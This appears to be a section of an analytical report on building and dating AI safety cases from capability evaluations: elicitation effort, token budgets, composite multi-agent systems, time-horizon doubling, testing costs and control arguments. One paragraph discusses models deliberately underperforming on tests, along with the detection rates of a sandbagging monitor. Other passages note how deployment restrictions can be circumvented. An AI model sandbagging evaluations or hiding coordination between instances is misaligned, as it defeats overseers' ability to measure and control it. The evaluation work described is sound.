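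The measure of spending also has to include more than tokens, because a system with a human director uses the director's time. METR's "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes, measures the costs of running the AI, computing power for experiments and human labour in dollars. METR compared the improvement people and AI achieved for the same money, with AI budgets of up to $10,000 a run. AI was better value only up to a limit, which ranged from nothing to $3,300 depending on the model. Evaluators could use the same method to compare all four setups on one scale.

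Developers' own spending is a guide to realistic budgets. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median OpenAI researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, and that the figure at the 90th percentile was $23,000. A test of automated research with a much smaller budget would not represent how the company's heavy users already work.

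### What elicitation standards cover

Elicitation standards set how hard evaluators should try before concluding that a model can't do something. Goemans and colleagues tie the effort to the threat. A test for risks from unskilled attackers may need only modest effort, while one for risks from skilled attackers requires the best known methods. Evaluators then refine the prompts, the scaffold and any extra training over several rounds, until the agent no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little improvement. An independent reviewer should check their records, including transcripts of the runs.

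Goemans and colleagues also want evaluators to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on examples of the task done well. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues called training on human demonstrations the best available method for an inability argument. If a model still fails after this training, poor prompting is less likely to be the cause. The method can miss an approach that works for the model but doesn't appear in the demonstrations. A state may also have better training examples than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software flaws.

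Later work makes some of these steps more exact. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) treats methods for improving a model's performance as a subject of study in their own right. The 2026 guidance for outside evaluators from NAAIMES, an international network, includes elicitation experiments in the design of an evaluation.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple procedure for long runs. Each agent could use between five million and 30 million tokens, ten to 1,000 times the usual amount. When its context passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier material with a summary. The agent could submit up to 999 answers, but another model ended the run if several in a row were essentially the same. The number of permitted answers should depend on the threat, because an attacker testing a program on a private computer can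 try many times, while someone hiding from investigators can't.

The template by Goemans and colleagues sets no token budget, and these methods would fill that gap. They would leave a larger one, because the template has no step for testing many instances together and the techniques in the inference study all work within one run. The researchers in that study examined parallel work by reanalysing those runs, so the agents never shared findings or divided a job. Evaluators who followed both the template and the study would have strong evidence about one agent but none about a team. They would need another rule for composite systems, such as varying the size and structure of the group until several rounds in a row bring little improvement.

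A model might also fail on purpose. METR looked for signs of this in 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that included the model's reasoning, and found none. In an earlier test, METR's monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of models reasoning about underperforming. A developer that tests groups of instances would have to check the messages between them as well as each one's reasoning. Goemans and colleagues consider deliberate failure less relevant to a safety case about misuse, but it could undermine one about an AI system seeking power.

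### A worked example

Suppose that a single agent has a four-hour horizon and the best composite system in any of the tests has a horizon five times as long, or 20 hours. The developer has justified a threshold of 160 hours and wants the safety case to last for six months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, METR's November 2026 figure, they grow by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

The composite system's projected horizon is then about 64 hours. That is below 160, so the case holds on central estimates.

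Now suppose that an independent team builds a composite system with a horizon 15 times the single agent's. Its horizon is 60 hours today and about 190 hours after six months, so the safety case fails. The single agent's score is the same in both versions, so the developer's conclusion depends entirely on how good a composite system the testers built.

The case holds for any multiplier up to about 12.6. If the developer measures a multiplier of five, the margin for all errors combined is a factor of 2.5. Measurement error alone could use up most of that margin. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the upper end of METR's confidence interval was about 2.2 times the central estimate. Applying the same ratio here raises the projection to roughly 140 hours, which leaves almost no room for composite systems that the testers missed. The case would fail for a model as hard to measure as Claude Opus 4.6, for which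 the upper end of the interval that Lee reports is 5.5 times the central estimate.

The example uses a four-hour horizon because the strongest models are no longer far enough below the threshold for the argument to work. METR's latest figure for leading models is about 40 hours on tasks that a program can check, and a fivefold multiplier would already put an agent with that horizon over the threshold.

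### When the case has to expire

The same calculation gives an expiry date. If L is the threshold, h the single agent's horizon, m the multiplier for composite systems, s an allowance for error and d the doubling time, the case lasts for

T = d × log₂(L / (s × m × h))

With no allowance for error, the system with a 20-hour horizon is three doublings from the 160-hour threshold and reaches it after 10.8 months. Doubling the allowance always shortens the time the safety case holds by one doubling time of the horizon.

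The growth rate matters just as much. METR found a doubling time of 196 days when it fitted a single trend to models going back to GPT-2. Growth can look faster when agents have larger token budgets. AISI found that its cybersecurity trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Purely as an illustration, the same difference would shorten a 3.6-month doubling time to 2.25 months.

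| Doubling time | 20-hour system | 20-hour system, with an error allowance of two | 60-hour system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 19 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| 3.6 months | 10.8 months | 7.2 months | 5.1 months |
| 2.25 months | 6.8 months | 4.5 months | 3.2 months |

A developer has to subtract the time spent on testing from the time the safety case stays valid. METR's evaluation of one agent takes at least one to two weeks, and a study with human participants can take months. If all the tests took three months, a case valid for 7.2 months would have 4.2 months left when the developer finished it.

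A doubling time describes successive models, so it applies directly if the safety case also covers the next models in development, as METR's 2025 assessment did. Composite systems built from one fixed model can still improve through better scaffolds, further training, cheaper computation and stronger partner models. They will probably improve more slowly, but nobody has measured how quickly their time horizons grow. Until someone does, the doubling time for new models is a cautious substitute.

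In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues allowed a year for improvements in scaffolding and prompting. If those improvements lengthened the horizon as fast as new models do, it would grow about tenfold in that year, and the 20-hour system would reach 200 hours. A safety case covering one year would need evidence that improvements to a fixed model lengthen its horizon more slowly than this.

Growth may also speed up during the life of the case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, during the period in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. A developer shouldn't simply halve the 3.6-month figure, because it may already include part of this acceleration. But a safety case that covers internal use has to count unreleased models,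 and its expiry date shouldn't be based only on the trend in public models.

The safety case's expiry date should depend on things people can observe without repeating every test. METR concluded in its 2025 assessment that forecasts should specify inputs, such as calendar time and computing power, because a forecast that covers "the next modest improvement" is circular. A developer could set an expiry date and end the case earlier if it trains the model further, a much stronger partner model appears, or a given budget buys many more tokens.

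### Untested systems, later scaffolds and the cost of testing

Even a long programme of tests leaves out most possible composite systems. Clymer and colleagues accept this, and require only that the testers be "sufficiently competitive" with the people and AI systems that might cause harm. A developer could measure this by giving an independent team the same budget and comparing the horizon of that team's best system with that of its own. If the independent team's horizon is 10% longer, a safety margin of a factor of 2.5 looks reasonable, but if it is three times as long, the developer's search was poor and the margin is too small.

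The evaluations could also check the developer's forecasts. Goemans and colleagues mention "prediction evals", which test how well someone can predict a model's results under new conditions. Before running a new kind of composite system, the developer could write down the horizon it expects the system to have. A record of accurate forecasts would be some reason to trust the developer's judgement about untested systems. It would be a weaker reason when a new method works very differently from the old ones, and a large surprise is also most likely in those cases.

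Others will keep improving scaffolds after release. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch public rankings of agents and technical forums, revise the safety case when circumstances change, and have an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Clymer and colleagues want outside auditors to keep checking whether the case holds and to revoke approval if it doesn't. Such monitoring lets a developer rely on a smaller margin than if it had to foresee every improvement.

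Goemans and colleagues list three weaknesses of monitoring among their defeaters. People who find a better method may keep it secret, harm may happen before anyone responds, and developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. An expiry date partly addresses the commercial problem, because the developer has to make a new case to continue instead of waiting for someone to prove that the old one has failed. It doesn't protect against a secret improvement made before that date.

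The tests would be expensive but affordable for a large company. Suppose each attempt costs $20,000, about what Carlini's compiler project cost. Six attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost $2.4 million, or $7.2 million across the three setups without a human director. A study with 20 people using the system and 20 without it, each working 160 hours at $150 an hour, would add nearly $1 million in pay. The total would be about $8.2 million, which is less than two OpenAI researchers would spend on agents in a working year if each spent $23,000 a day.

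Showing that a risk is low costs much more than showing a time horizon. If a system fails a task six times out of six, its true success rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the system would have to fail 299 times in a row. At $20,000 an attempt, that would cost about $6 million for one task and one setup. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Failure on one task is also weak evidence about others, since AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, even as they improve overall.

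Clymer and colleagues suggest testing parts of the dangerous task and easier versions of it, which takes fewer resources. A system's failure at even a 20-hour version of a 1,000-hour attack is better evidence of a wide margin than a few failures at the full attack. This works only while the system is weak enough to fail the easier versions. AISI is also developing ways to predict results at high budgets from runs at lower budgets, but it lists this as an open question. A developer who relies on such predictions needs to widen the margin to allow for their errors.

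### Claims limited to one deployment

A developer that can't support a claim about every possible system could argue more narrowly that people using its hosted service can't cause the harm, given limits on how much they can spend, how many instances they can run at once and what information those instances can retain. Evaluators would then have far fewer systems to test, and could stop raising the budget when they reached the spending limit.

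A safety case that relies on restrictions is a control argument rather than an inability argument, which Clymer and colleagues require to hold even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction. The developer therefore has to show that the restrictions work against people who try to get round them. Some restrictions are much weaker than they appear. For example, taking away a model's memory doesn't stop a user from keeping notes and supplying them to the next instance, which is how the Towers of Hanoi system made a million moves.

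The composite tests are still useful in a control argument because they can show which limit matters most and how much a composite system gains if that limit fails. If spending makes little difference but a shared workspace makes a large one, the case depends on restricting shared workspaces.

Limits on a hosted service don't apply to someone who has the weights, such as a thief, anyone who downloads an open model, or the developer's own staff if they work outside the service. A claim about customers therefore can't be applied to research inside the company, where people may have larger budgets and fewer restrictions.

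Open release removes the other protections too. Clymer and colleagues note that monitoring progress in scaffolding helps only if the developer can withdraw the model, which requires secure weights. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take an open model offline, so its safety case needs more foresight. An expiry date can oblige a developer to stop offering a service, but copies of an open model will still work after that date. The margin for an open model has to cover every improvement people might make for as long as they can run it.
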